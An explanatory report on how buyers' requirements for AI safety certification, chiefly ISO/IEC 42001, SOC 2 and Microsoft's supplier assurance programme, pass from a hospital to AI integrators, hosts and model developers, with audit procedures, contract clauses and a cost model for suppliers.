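# How safety certification requirements spread through AI developer, host and integrator supply chains

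## Certificates and the firms in the AI supply chain

In safety certification, an independent body examines a firm, system or product and gives written assurance that it meets a stated standard. Many firms first seek a certificate because a customer will not buy without one. Some then ask their own suppliers for one, so one buyer's requirement can reach companies that the buyer has never dealt with. Whether such a requirement can reach the companies behind an artificial intelligence product depends first on how those companies are connected.

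The links between firms in the AI supply chain are fairly new. Early machine-learning teams collected their own data and trained and tested their own models. According to *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), outsourcing began with data labelling and sped up sharply after 2022, when general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT let businesses adapt a capable model instead of training one from scratch. Several organisations now commonly contribute to a single product.

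### A hospital buys an assistant

For example, a hospital might want software that answers questions patients type on its website. The software would draft replies about appointments or prescriptions and pass anything urgent to a nurse.

The hospital buys the assistant from an *integrator*, a firm that builds a product or service on someone else's model and sells or installs it. The model comes from a *developer*, a firm that trains AI models and supplies them to others. It runs at a *host*, a cloud company that runs models or rents out computers to run them on. The hospital signs one contract, with the integrator, and pays it a yearly fee. The integrator signs separate contracts with the developer, which it pays for use of the model, and with the host, which it pays for the computers. The hospital has no contract with the developer or the host, so it has to go through the integrator if it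 wants something from either.

Purchasing departments count a supplier's distance from the buyer in *tiers*. The integrator sells to the hospital, so it is at tier one. The developer and the host sell to the integrator, so they are at tier two.

| Firm | Has contracts with | Pays | Sees at first hand | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Integrator | Integrator | Patients' messages, the replies, complaints | How the developer trained the model; the host's security |
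| Integrator | Hospital, developer, host | Developer, host | The assistant's instructions, settings and logs | The developer's training data and internal tests; the inside of the host's data centres |
| Developer | Integrator, its own suppliers | Its own suppliers | The model, its training data and test results | The hospital's routines and the patients' circumstances |
| Host | Integrator, its own suppliers | Its own suppliers | Machines, networks, records of access | Whether a reply makes medical sense |

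The last two columns matter most for certification. Hopkins and colleagues draw the supply chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point and an arrow runs from it to whatever someone builds with it. A firm generally knows the models and datasets one step upstream of its own, sometimes two, but seldom the whole graph. This gap in knowledge can cause harm. For example, if an integrator adapts a model using medical questions on which the developer had already trained it, the model may be overconfident on those questions, and the integrator, unaware of the overlap, has no reason to check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap from a legal perspective: the firms that customise a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, users know best what they will do with it, and nobody has complete information.

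*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that changing one component of an AI system, such as compressing a model so that it runs more cheaply, can affect components that other firms manage. Car parts keep their properties when assembled, so certifying each part gives some assurance about the whole car. That reasoning is much weaker for an adapted model, because the firms' contributions blend and are hard to tell apart afterwards.

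A hospital can try to find out what is in its AI supply chain by asking precise questions. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) works through a hospital's negotiations for a chatbot that advises its doctors. The chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model, but switches to a general one without notice when the medical model is unavailable. Once the hospital knows this, it can require a visible warning whenever the general model is running. But somebody at the hospital has to know enough to ask, and Sheh and Geappen add that most makers of the large underlying models take a "trust us" approach and allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers. A certificate is attractive to such a buyer because it replaces an inspection that the hospital could not carry out, at a company with no obligations to it, with a document that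 the integrator can collect and pass on.

### One firm, several roles

Real supply chains are more complicated than the example. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and searched news articles, press releases and company blogs for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, which after filtering gave a network of 4,520 organisations and over 37,000 links. The map is the fullest picture available of the top of the chain, but it omits private deals and is densest around the large model providers, where the search began, so it may miss firms such as a small integrator selling to hospitals.

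Firms on that map often fill several roles. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot, and some cloud companies also train models and sell applications. Firms also get access to models by different routes. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If the hospital's integrator bought its model that way, it might deal only with the host, and the developer would be one tier further away.

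A certificate's scope is the set of services, sites and activities it covers. A company that develops, hosts and integrates AI systems may hold a certificate for its hosting alone. A hospital that buys the company's chatbot would learn nothing about the chatbot from that certificate, even though the certificate is genuine.

### Standards, certifiers and accreditors

The standards in most of these cases come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not issue certificates. Separate companies, called certification bodies, send auditors to check a firm against the standard, then grant or refuse the certificate.

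*Accreditation* is official recognition that a certification body is competent to certify against a given standard. It usually comes from a national accreditation body. An international association manages these bodies' recognition of one another's work. Since 1 January 2026 that association has been the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), according to a page of the same name by ANAB, an American accreditation body. Accreditation is optional, and ISO advises that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so the hospital has to find out whether its integrator's certifier is reputable.

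ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management are *management-system standards*, which cover how an organisation runs its processes and set no level of performance for its products. The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is also a management-system standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023 (ISO, 2023), and some hosts and developers are already certified against it.

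### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A firm that wants to conform starts by working out its own role. The standard names providers, producers, customers and partners such as integrators, and the role affects which requirements apply and how far. Next the firm draws the boundary of its management system. So the integrator and the host in the example could each hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while operating quite different controls. (A *control*, in this vocabulary, is any measure that keeps a risk in check or alters it.)

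Senior managers then have to adopt an AI policy and assign people responsibility for the system and for reporting on it. The firm has to assess its AI risks by a repeatable method, weighing the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk it set in advance. A separate impact assessment covers what could happen to people when the firm deploys the AI system as intended and when somebody misuses it in a foreseeable way. For the messaging assistant, that would include what could happen to a patient who describes chest pain in words that the software classifies as a routine query.

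After ranking the risks, the firm chooses its controls and checks them against a reference list in the standard's Annex A. It may omit a listed control if it explains why in a document called the *statement of applicability*. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The later clauses cover documentation, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews, and correcting problems.

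This takes a good deal of work, and a firm that does it honestly will probably know its product better. But the firm sets its own thresholds, because these clauses don't limit how often the assistant may miss an urgent message. An integrator that measured a poor rate, documented it and had a manager accept it could still conform, provided that its process was in order and its reasons were sound. The statement of applicability is therefore more useful to a careful buyer than the certificate. The standard requires firms to make their necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

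### How the audit runs

ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general rulebook for certifiers, governs the audit. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary of the rules by the accreditation body IAS, describes the steps. The firm applies, stating the scope it wants and any outsourced processes that affect conformity. In stage 1 the auditors read the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they go on site and interview staff, watch processes and look through records to see whether the system works in practice. Where practice departs from the standard, they record a nonconformity, but they may not suggest a remedy because they would later be judging their own advice.

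People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. Major nonconformities have to be fixed first, while minor ones need only a plan for fixing them. If the certifier cannot verify within six months that a major one has been fixed, it has to repeat stage 2. After granting the certificate, it returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and for a full recertification audit in the third year. Some certifiers have tried issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure the client paid for the next visit, but European Accreditation (2026) ruled in March that the certificate must show the three-year cycle.

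ISO (2025) has since added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets further requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge them. Auditors still work by sampling, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. Under the rulebook, a certification audit is also not an audit of legal compliance. Yearly visits suit the messaging assistant less well than a factory whose processes change slowly, because the developer may replace the underlying model between visits. The hospital then depends on the integrator to notice any difference through its own monitoring.

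### SOC 2 reports and self-attestation

Buyers of cloud services, particularly American ones, often ask for a SOC 2 report instead of a certificate. A SOC 2 report is an *attestation report*, an accountant's signed opinion on a firm's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Buyers treat it much like a certificate, but accountants insist that the two are different. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* describes a SOC 2 report as an examination that only a licensed accountant can sign, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

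The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a type 2 report, the more demanding version, the accountant judges both the design of the controls and whether they worked over a period of time. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists three main parts of such a report: the firm's description of its system, its management's written assertion that the description is accurate and the controls effective, and the accountant's opinion, with the tests and their results.

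These reports normally circulate only among customers, prospective customers, regulators and others who know the system, but ANS (2025), a cloud company in Manchester, posted one on its website. It covers one category, security, for the year to 31 July 2025. Some 120 pages describe the controls and show which ones the accountant tested and how each test came out, whereas an ISO certificate would give only the overall result.

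The accountant discloses that the examination of ANS left out the services of Microsoft Azure, which ANS uses for cloud hosting. The favourable opinion on ANS therefore assumes that Azure's controls worked, and that the customers' own controls did too. A firm may have its supplier's controls included in the examination or carve them out. If the hospital's integrator carves out its host in the same way, the hospital needs the host's report too, so a buyer who reads the report closely has a reason to extend its request to the next supplier up the chain.

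The cheapest kind of assurance is *self-attestation*, a firm's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. ISO's system allows this, since organisations can follow its standards for their own benefit without ever seeking a certificate (ISO, 2006). The integrator could write to the hospital that it follows ISO/IEC 42001. The letter might well be true, but the hospital would have only the integrator's word and whatever the contract provides for a false statement. The management assertion in a SOC 2 report is a similar statement, except that an accountant has tested it.

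### The cascade

In a *cascade*, a buyer passes a certification requirement to its supplier, which passes it to its own suppliers, and so on. In the example, the cascade begins when the hospital's contract requires the integrator to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the messaging assistant in its scope. It continues if the integrator demands a certificate from the developer and the host, either by choice or because the hospital's contract contains a *flow-down clause*, which obliges a supplier to impose the same requirement on its subcontractors. The developer might then demand one from the company that labels its training data. The cascade ends wherever a buyer does not ask for a certificate, or a supplier can refuse and keep the sale. A large customer can influence its providers, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), but developers that bundle their models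 with tools can also lock in the firms that build on them, and a locked-in integrator is poorly placed to make demands.

The spread of the requirement can largely be measured by counting the integrators, developers and hosts that hold a certificate, and recording its scope and whether they sought it because a customer asked. Whether the requirement changes conduct is harder to establish. If the integrator already tested its assistant thoroughly and merely wrote up the tests for the auditor, the hospital has gained some information but its patients are no safer. Careful firms may also certify earlier than careless ones, so comparing firms with and without certificates can overstate the certificate's effect. Even a demanding standard is of little use if buyers cannot trust the audit. The integrator chooses and pays its certifier, while the hospital relies on the result but takes no part in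 the audit.

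## How a buyer makes a certificate a condition of purchase

The hospital in the example can ask for a certificate at several points, from inviting bids to ending the contract. These points differ mainly in what the hospital can do if the integrator has no certificate.

### Before anyone signs

A buyer's mildest option is to ask about certification in the tender, the document that invites suppliers to bid. The hospital might ask whether the bidder holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and give, say, five points out of a hundred for a yes. A bidder without one can still win on price, but a firm that loses a few tenders by less than five points may decide to get certified.

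Once only a few bidders remain, the hospital's security staff may send them a questionnaire, which can be very long. They may ask who can read the patients' messages, which model the assistant uses, where it runs, and how soon the integrator would report a breach. The answers are self-attestation, and those about the developer and the host are only as reliable as the integrator's own knowledge. The hospital can ask for more detail or drop a bidder whose answers raise concerns.

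The hospital can also make the certificate a condition of award, so that a bid without one fails however good the product is. This condition applies only until the contract is signed, and the certificate can lapse after that. A careful buyer names the standard, the service the certificate must cover and the accreditation it expects the certifier to hold. The requirement reduces the number of bidders and may exclude the best one.

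### In the contract

A contract gives the hospital more to enforce, but usually only against the integrator, because a contract binds those who signed it. Microsoft's standard purchase terms contain strong versions of most of the available tools, as one would expect of terms the buyer wrote. A separately signed agreement can override them (Microsoft, 2024), which is presumably how more powerful suppliers negotiate better terms.

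A warranty is a promise that something is true or will stay true. Microsoft's suppliers warrant that they will obey laws on AI and keep suitable security measures in place. The hospital could have the integrator warrant that its certificate will stay current for as long as the assistant runs. If the integrator breaks that promise, the hospital can claim damages, but it usually has to show a loss, and a lapsed certificate may cause no measurable loss. Microsoft's terms bar either side from claiming indirect losses, such as lost profits, except for breaches of privacy, security and AI obligations.

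An audit right lets the buyer check a supplier's work itself. Microsoft may inspect and test what it buys at any time and place, and its suppliers must keep quality and performance reports during the contract and for four years afterwards. The hospital could copy the clause, but it has no one who can judge an AI firm's testing, and the right would cover only the integrator, not the integrator's own suppliers.

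A buyer can influence the next tier of suppliers by insisting on approving subcontractors. Microsoft's suppliers need its written consent before they subcontract any of the work. A supplier of cloud services must use the cloud company named in its order and give at least 90 days' notice before changing it, and Microsoft may end the order if it rejects the change. These terms let Microsoft reject a tier-two firm but give it no direct control over how that firm operates. A buyer could use such terms to reject any host without a certificate, although Microsoft's terms do not require this.

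A flow-down clause goes further by extending the buyer's terms to subcontractors. Microsoft's suppliers must get each subcontractor to accept, in writing, terms that protect Microsoft at least as well as the supplier's own, and the supplier stays fully liable for what the subcontractor does. The subcontractor must also agree that Microsoft is an "intended third-party beneficiary" of the subcontract, which lets Microsoft enforce it without having signed a contract with the subcontractor. American defence contracts also use flow-down clauses, backed by government regulations. The hospital would probably struggle to get such a clause signed, because an integrator that buys access to a model on a large developer's standard terms can't add terms to protect a hospital.

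The last remedies are suspension and termination. Microsoft can suspend a supplier's work by written notice, and can terminate with or without cause while paying for little more than what it has already accepted or received. Termination is a poor response to a missing certificate, because the hospital would lose its assistant and its staff would go back to answering every message by hand, even though the lack of a certificate had not yet harmed anyone. A buyer needs a remedy stronger than a warning but short of termination, and Microsoft's is to stop placing new orders.

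### Microsoft's supplier programme

Microsoft makes certification a condition of purchase through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme. According to Microsoft's *SSPA* web page, the programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or use AI systems, in their work for the company. The purchase terms require suppliers to take part at their own expense and to follow Microsoft's "then current" data protection requirements. This wording lets Microsoft change the rules by publishing a new edition, without amending existing contracts.

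Suppose the hospital's integrator also wants to sell Microsoft an assistant for Microsoft's own staff. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) sets out version 12 of the rules for suppliers. The integrator first fills in a profile of the work it wants to be eligible for, stating what data it will handle, where, and whether it uses subcontractors. For AI, it declares itself a *publisher* or a *deployer*. A publisher develops, owns, manages or controls an AI system that it provides to Microsoft. A deployer configures, hosts, integrates or runs one, whoever built it. These labels do not correspond exactly to developer, host and integrator. The integrator trained no model, but it controls the assistant it sells, so it could reasonably call itself a publisher, while a host would be a deployer. Microsoft wants the same assurance from both.

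The profile determines which requirements the integrator receives. The AI requirements are Section K of a longer document on data protection, and there are 13 of them in the edition that Microsoft (2026) issued with the guide. The supplier needs a plan for AI incidents that states how long it would take to roll back the system or switch off a feature. It has to log failures and hallucinations, and what it did about them. It also has to define acceptable error ranges for each intended use, including false positives and false negatives, and document its defences against known attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). If the system proves unfit for a use, the supplier has to tell its customers and either deal with the problem or retire the system. These requirements are much more concrete than those in ISO/IEC 42001, though here too the supplier chooses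 its own error ranges.

Someone with authority to sign for the integrator then attests to each item, and does so again every year. The integrator has 90 days to respond, and Microsoft does not allow the programme's staff to grant extensions. The integrator can mark an item as not applicable if it explains why, and Microsoft's reviewers check the explanation.

A firm that handles only ordinary personal data, on its own premises and without subcontractors, can satisfy Microsoft with its signature alone. A supplier of AI systems must also provide an outside check, either an independent assessment against Section K or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

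If the integrator opts for the assessment, it chooses and pays the assessor, who may be an accountant, a certified ISO auditor or the holder of a credential from a recognised privacy or security association. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) instructs assessors to check that the supplier's self-attestation is accurate, not to decide which items apply. Against each item they may enter "compliant", "does not apply", or a conflict with local law or with the contract. They cannot enter "not compliant", and the supplier must fix any failing before it submits the letter. This gets problems fixed, which is presumably the aim, but a supplier that passed easily submits much the same table as one that spent two months fixing problems. Assessors do confirm that they have noted any problems in a remarks column, and Microsoft can ask for their working papers.

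An integrator can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of an assessor's letter, but it must still attest to the whole of Section K. Its auditor has tested it against ISO's standard and not against Microsoft's list, so Microsoft relies largely on the integrator's word for duties such as reporting when the assistant fails at an intended use. The certificate's commercial advantage is that the integrator can show it to both Microsoft and the hospital. The assessor's letter covers only work done under the supplier's Microsoft account and would mean little to the hospital.

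When the paperwork is complete, the integrator's status turns Green. Microsoft's purchasing software checks for Green status and the right approvals before it allows a purchase, and a new supplier cannot start work without them. An existing supplier that misses the 90-day deadline turns Red, and Microsoft will not process new orders within the programme's scope until the supplier is Green again. A supplier that changes its profile and does not complete the resulting tasks risks losing its account in the payment system.

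This software check probably does more to enforce the requirement than any clause in the contract. The order does not go through if a document is missing, so nobody at Microsoft has to decide whether the document is worth a quarrel with a useful supplier. But the check depends on people describing the work correctly, because suppliers control their own profiles and the software compares an order with the approvals on file. If a manager orders "customer support" and nobody mentions the model that drafts the replies, Section K may never be applied.

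### How the AI rules changed

Microsoft (2024) first included AI rules in version 10 of its requirements, published that October. This version introduced Section K, which had 18 items. The requirements defined a *sensitive use* as one whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, risk physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

Version 10's requirements do not mention ISO/IEC 42001, though the edition is often described as making the standard compulsory for such uses. That description comes from Schellman, an audit firm with a commercial interest in such a requirement, which told suppliers with sensitive AI uses that they "will be required to obtain ISO 42001 certification". An earlier Schellman article, Cloud Security Alliance's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024), mentioned only "important references"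 to the standard.

The next edition of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (version 11, April 2025) clearly required the certificate for any service involving a sensitive use, such as credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and treatment, or mental health systems. So Schellman was probably right about version 10, or at worst a few months early.

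Version 12, dated March 2026, no longer contains the rule. The category of sensitive use is also gone from both the guide and Section K.

| | Version 10 (October 2024) | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the AI rules | Suppliers whose services involve AI systems | Publishers of AI systems only | Publishers and deployers |
| Sensitive uses | ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory, according to Schellman | ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory | No separate category |
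| Other AI uses | ISO/IEC 42001 optional, according to Schellman | An assessment, or ISO/IEC 42001 together with ISO's security and privacy certificates | An assessment of Section K, or ISO/IEC 42001 |

In 2025, a firm selling Microsoft a tool that helped diagnose illness had to hold the certificate. The same firm can now hire an assessor to check 13 items instead. It also has a wider choice of assessors, because version 12 dropped version 11's rule that AI assessments had to come from firms on Microsoft's preferred list.

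Section K also changed. Version 10 required suppliers to have testers deliberately attack the system (red teaming), fix what they found before deployment, and disclose which demographic groups might get worse results. Version 12 omits these requirements. Schellman reports that Microsoft also shortened the section by merging separate items on accountability and on training. The one notable addition is a ban on "prohibited" AI practices in work for Microsoft.

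Microsoft gives no reason in the guide for dropping the compulsory certificate. Perhaps too few suppliers could get certified in time. Or perhaps the company concluded that a certificate for how a firm manages its AI is weak evidence that a particular diagnostic tool is safe, which would be a better reason. Version 12 requires less of the riskiest suppliers than version 11 did, and extends the rules to deployers, whom version 11 did not cover.

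### The supplier's own model provider

One item in Section K concerns the developer whose model the integrator's assistant uses. A supplier that works with AI suppliers of its own should have a signed agreement with them covering data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incident response. Microsoft can ask to see the agreement, but it does not ask for the developer's certificate or test results, or for an assessment of the developer. Section K also makes the integrator, as the supplier, responsible for keeping third-party AI components up to date.

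The developer would face more requirements if it counted as a subcontractor, which Microsoft defines as a third party to whom the supplier delegates its obligations. The accounting firm RSM lists formal agreements with subcontractors among the new requirements of version 11. Under version 12, those agreements must protect Microsoft at least as well as the supplier's own contract does. That contract requires the supplier to take part in SSPA, so version 12, read strictly, could also require subcontractors to attest every year. But the guide gives subcontractors no forms to fill in. It requires the supplier to disclose which subcontractors will handle Microsoft's data and the countries where they will process personal data.

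It is unclear whether a model provider counts as a subcontractor. Microsoft expects most suppliers of online software to declare a subcontractor if Microsoft's data is stored on another company's cloud, so the integrator's host probably counts. A developer that receives the same data in prompts seems to be in much the same position as the host, but an integrator could argue that it has bought a component and delegated nothing. Version 11 acknowledged that third-party AI might or might not be a subcontractor and referred suppliers to the definition.

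When Microsoft buys a model directly, however, the developer is a tier-one supplier, and the guide lists large language models among the systems that make a supplier a publisher. Even so, a supplier can avoid a requirement by citing a contract clause that overrides it, and an assessor may enter "contractual conflict" as an answer. A developer whose model Microsoft badly wants may well be able to negotiate such a clause.

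The guide is also less specific about AI certificates than about security certificates. Suppliers of online software cannot submit a certificate for a data centre, and reviewers check that their ISO 27001 security certificate covers the contracted service. Microsoft gives no such instructions for ISO/IEC 42001 AI certificates, and nowhere requires the certifier to be accredited. A reviewer might still notice that an AI certificate has the wrong scope, but the written rules would not require the supplier to replace it.

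### Asking and insisting

Microsoft's strictest requirement is for payment card data. The card industry requires Microsoft to meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and Microsoft in turn requires evidence of compliance from any supplier that handles card data on its behalf. A supplier that stores or processes its customers' payment data must hold the top tier of certification. AI suppliers can instead choose between a certificate and an assessor's letter, and suppliers handling low-risk data need only provide a signature. One company's programme is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is consistent with the idea that buyers are strictest about certification when someone else requires it of them.

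Microsoft is also an unusual buyer. It can afford to write its own requirements, employ reviewers and build the result into its purchasing software, and many suppliers want its business enough to accept this. The hospital doesn't have the staff to write a Section K, and its orders are too small to make suppliers answer one. For a buyer of that size, a certificate that the integrator already holds for other customers may be the only outside check available.

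Banks, insurers and public bodies also buy AI, and some are large enough to run a programme like Microsoft's. Microsoft's documents don't show how many of these buyers refuse to buy without a certificate and how many merely ask about one. A survey of buyers who "ask for" ISO/IEC 42001 would include the hospital that gives it five points out of a hundred, along with any buyer whose questionnaire has a box for it. To count the hard requirements, someone would have to check each tender to see whether a bidder without a certificate could have won.

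## When a supplier certifies and asks the same of its own suppliers

An integrator that refuses the hospital's request for a certificate may lose a few points in a tender, while one that ignores Microsoft's requirements loses the order. In both cases, the integrator can weigh the business at risk against the cost of complying. If it decides not to certify, the cascade usually stops at tier one, because a firm without a certificate rarely has much reason to demand one from its host.

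### The supplier's choice

Let V be the margin that the integrator earns each year on contracts whose buyers ask for a certificate, meaning the price minus the cost of doing the work. Let q be the chance that those buyers would really drop a supplier without one, and C the yearly cost of getting and keeping it. If the integrator certifies, it keeps V and pays C. If it refuses, it keeps (1 − q)V on average. Certifying pays when V − C is greater than (1 − q)V, which simplifies to:

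qV > C

Tender requirements are a poor guide to q, because a hospital can add a box for ISO/IEC 42001 to its questionnaire at no cost. The integrator's sales staff probably have a fair idea whether any customer has ever left because the integrator didn't tick a box like that.

C is hard to estimate because most published prices come from firms that sell certification services. ISO 42001 Consultant, a consultant's website, gives estimated ranges for the total cost of a first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, including the firm's own staff time, consultants, new software and the auditor's fee. The table below applies the middle of those ranges to two invented integrators, with 40 and 3,000 staff. It spreads the cost over the certificate's three years and adds the price of another full audit in both the second and third years. Surveillance audits are shorter than full audits, so this allowance leaves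 some money for the staff who keep the system running.

| | Small integrator (40 staff) | Large integrator (3,000 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| First certificate, estimated range | $22,000–61,000 | $130,000–350,000 |
| Middle of the range | $41,500 | $240,000 |
| Allowance for years two and three | $12,000 | $45,000 |
| C, the yearly cost | about $18,000 | $95,000 |
| V, the yearly margin at stake (assumed) | $60,000 | $2 million |
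| Lowest q at which certifying pays | about 30% | about 5% |

The large firm should certify even if it thinks its customers are almost certainly bluffing, while the small firm should certify only if it believes that nearly one in three would leave. The large firm has 75 times the staff but pays only about five times as much, or $32 per employee compared with $450 at the small firm. This is partly because an audit has a minimum length. For the older security standard ISO 27001, ISMS Directory's *How Much Does ISO 27001 Certification Cost in 2026* puts the audit of a company with ten or fewer staff at around five days, with an average price of $1,500 a day.

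Certification may cost the small firm more than the table shows. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, reports that the audit firm Schellman quotes $20,000 to $40,000 for the first year's audits, several times the $4,000 to $8,000 assumed in the table for a firm with fewer than 100 staff. If the small integrator paid $30,000 for its first audit and its other costs stayed the same, C would rise to about $26,000, and certifying would pay only if q were above 43%.

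### One certificate, several buyers

Suppose the small integrator's $60,000 comes from three hospitals, each worth $20,000 a year and each with a 30% chance of leaving. The integrator's expected loss is then $6,000 a year per hospital, far less than the certificate costs. The expected loss from all three is $18,000, roughly the cost of the certificate, and a fourth such hospital would push it above that cost. Several buyers can therefore lead a supplier to certify when none of them could have done so alone, even if they never speak to one another.

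This works only if the hospitals all accept the same document. If each hospital required its own audit, C would grow with every new customer and the fourth hospital would change nothing. A widely recognised standard therefore has an advantage over a better one that one buyer wrote for itself.

*ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) lists firms that want a standard way to answer their clients' AI questionnaires among those seeking certification, and any hours they save reduce C. An existing ISO 27001 certificate also reduces C, because *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) reports that firms with one can adapt the risk process, internal audits and management reviews they already have. Both articles come from auditors who sell the service, but the two standards do overlap.

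V can include contracts that the firm hopes to win. Shrav Mehta, chief executive of Secureframe, which sells compliance software, made this argument to Asplund in *Shrav Mehta, CEO of Secureframe, on building a TurboTax for security compliance*. He said that start-ups used to seek certifications such as SOC 2 at around a hundred employees, and that the average company seeking them now has 10 to 20. In his account, software made compliance cheaper, which lowered C, and small and mid-sized buyers began to ask for it as well as large ones, which raised V.

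### What suppliers do instead

A supplier that would lose money by certifying can refuse and hope the buyer doesn't insist, or it can give up the customer. Giving up the customer makes sense when the buyer is certain to insist (q is 1) and V is smaller than C. An integrator with one demanding customer worth $10,000 a year would not spend $18,000 to keep it. Some buyers accept losing suppliers this way. In the Federal Register (2024), the US defence department responded to complaints about the cost of its cybersecurity certification by saying that a small business unable to meet the security rules should not receive the sensitive information those rules protect.

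Some suppliers can ask for a waiver or more time. The same defence rules let a contractor ask the department's chief information officer to approve a different security measure, and let it postpone certain requirements for up to 180 days. A supplier's chances of getting either presumably depend on how hard it would be to replace, and that difficulty also keeps its q low.

Self-attestation costs less than outside certification, if the buyer accepts it. Lazarus Alliance's *Cutting the Costs of CMMC* reproduces the department's estimates that a small firm at the middle level of its programme would pay $37,196 every three years for a self-assessment or $104,670 for an outside certification, a difference of about $22,500 a year. The department describes these figures as averages, not market prices.

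The hardest response for a buyer to notice is a certificate with a narrow scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm sets the boundary of its own management system. Manimbo and Sigman describe a very explicit scope that names the AI systems covered and the firm's role in them. An integrator could certify a small appointment-reminder tool and leave out the messaging assistant. The audit would be shorter, the integrator could display the same certificate on its website, and a hospital that never read the scope would be satisfied. A count of certified firms would not distinguish this integrator from one that certified everything it sells.

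### Why a certified firm asks its own suppliers

A flow-down clause may require a certified integrator to ask its host for a certificate. Even without such a clause, the integrator has reasons to ask, because the hospital will blame it if the host fails and its auditor will want to know how it controls its suppliers. It could send the host a questionnaire and study the answers every year, but filing a copy of the host's certificate takes only a few minutes, and the host pays for the certificate.

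Mehta also described to Asplund "this kind of network effect", in which a company with a SOC 2 report comes to think that all its sensitive vendors need one. Mehta profits when companies believe this and gave no figures. The remark plausibly describes how security staff think, but it covers only the vendors a company considers sensitive, which may be a small share of the total. A company also has more to lose by asking when a supplier is hard to replace or raises its prices to recover the cost of certification. The best evidence on how often certified firms pass the demand on comes from manufacturing.

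SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and the payment-card standard PCI DSS all have rules on suppliers, but none requires certified firms to buy only from certified suppliers. Such a requirement would automatically spread certification from each supplier to its own suppliers.

### SOC 2: assess the vendor, then carve it out

Criterion CC9.2 of AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a firm to assess and manage the risks from its vendors and business partners. The criterion's "points of focus" include setting compliance requirements for vendors, reviewing their performance, having a procedure for ending the relationship, and periodically assessing the risks from vendors' own vendors. An integrator with a SOC 2 report therefore has some reason to think about the company that labels the developer's training data.

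The criterion does not require a vendor to have a SOC 2 report. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, the points of focus are only examples, and some may not apply to a given organisation. An integrator that reviewed its host carefully by questionnaire could satisfy its accountant. AICPA has revised the points of focus since 2020, but the criteria still date from 2017, according to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, which is based on a copy downloaded in November 2026.

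The choice between including a supplier's controls and carving them out has more effect on the chain. The integrator can include them only if the host agrees to let the integrator's accountant test its controls, to help describe its system and to sign its own written assertion. Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use* (2022) reports that firms rarely do this, and that those that do usually have a small supplier without a report. The hospital then gets everything in one document, but the supplier goes through an examination without getting a report it can show to anyone else.

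Most of Schellman's clients carve their suppliers out of their own reports, generally because those suppliers have reports themselves. The integrator must still monitor the host, and the hospital, like a customer of ANS, will want the host's report too, although SOC 2 does not require one. In practice, the host has often had a report for years. Schneider Downs' *Subservice Organizations Role and Impact on SOC Report* names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the typical hosts, and another request to one of them does not increase the number of firms with reports.

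Accountants apply a stricter rule in another examination they offer, SOC for Cybersecurity, which covers a whole organisation's security programme. According to a comparison posted on the US Department of Labor's website, management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that a third party performs, and the programme's description has to cover them all.

### ISO/IEC 42001: have a process for suppliers

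*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) is an identical Indian edition of the AI standard. Clause 8.1 requires a firm to control any outside process, product or service that matters to its AI management system. Under control A.10.3 in Annex A, the firm needs a process to ensure that what it buys from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. Control A.10.2 calls for the firm to divide responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers and customers.

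Applied to the messaging assistant, the guidance in Annex B suggests that the integrator should consider how much risk the developer and the host each bring when deciding which firms to use, what to require of them and how closely to monitor them. It should also obtain adequate documentation for the model. If the model does not perform as intended, or affects patients in ways that conflict with the integrator's approach, the integrator should require the developer to correct it. A small integrator may find it hard to require anything of a large developer, but the guidance also lets it work with the developer towards a correction.

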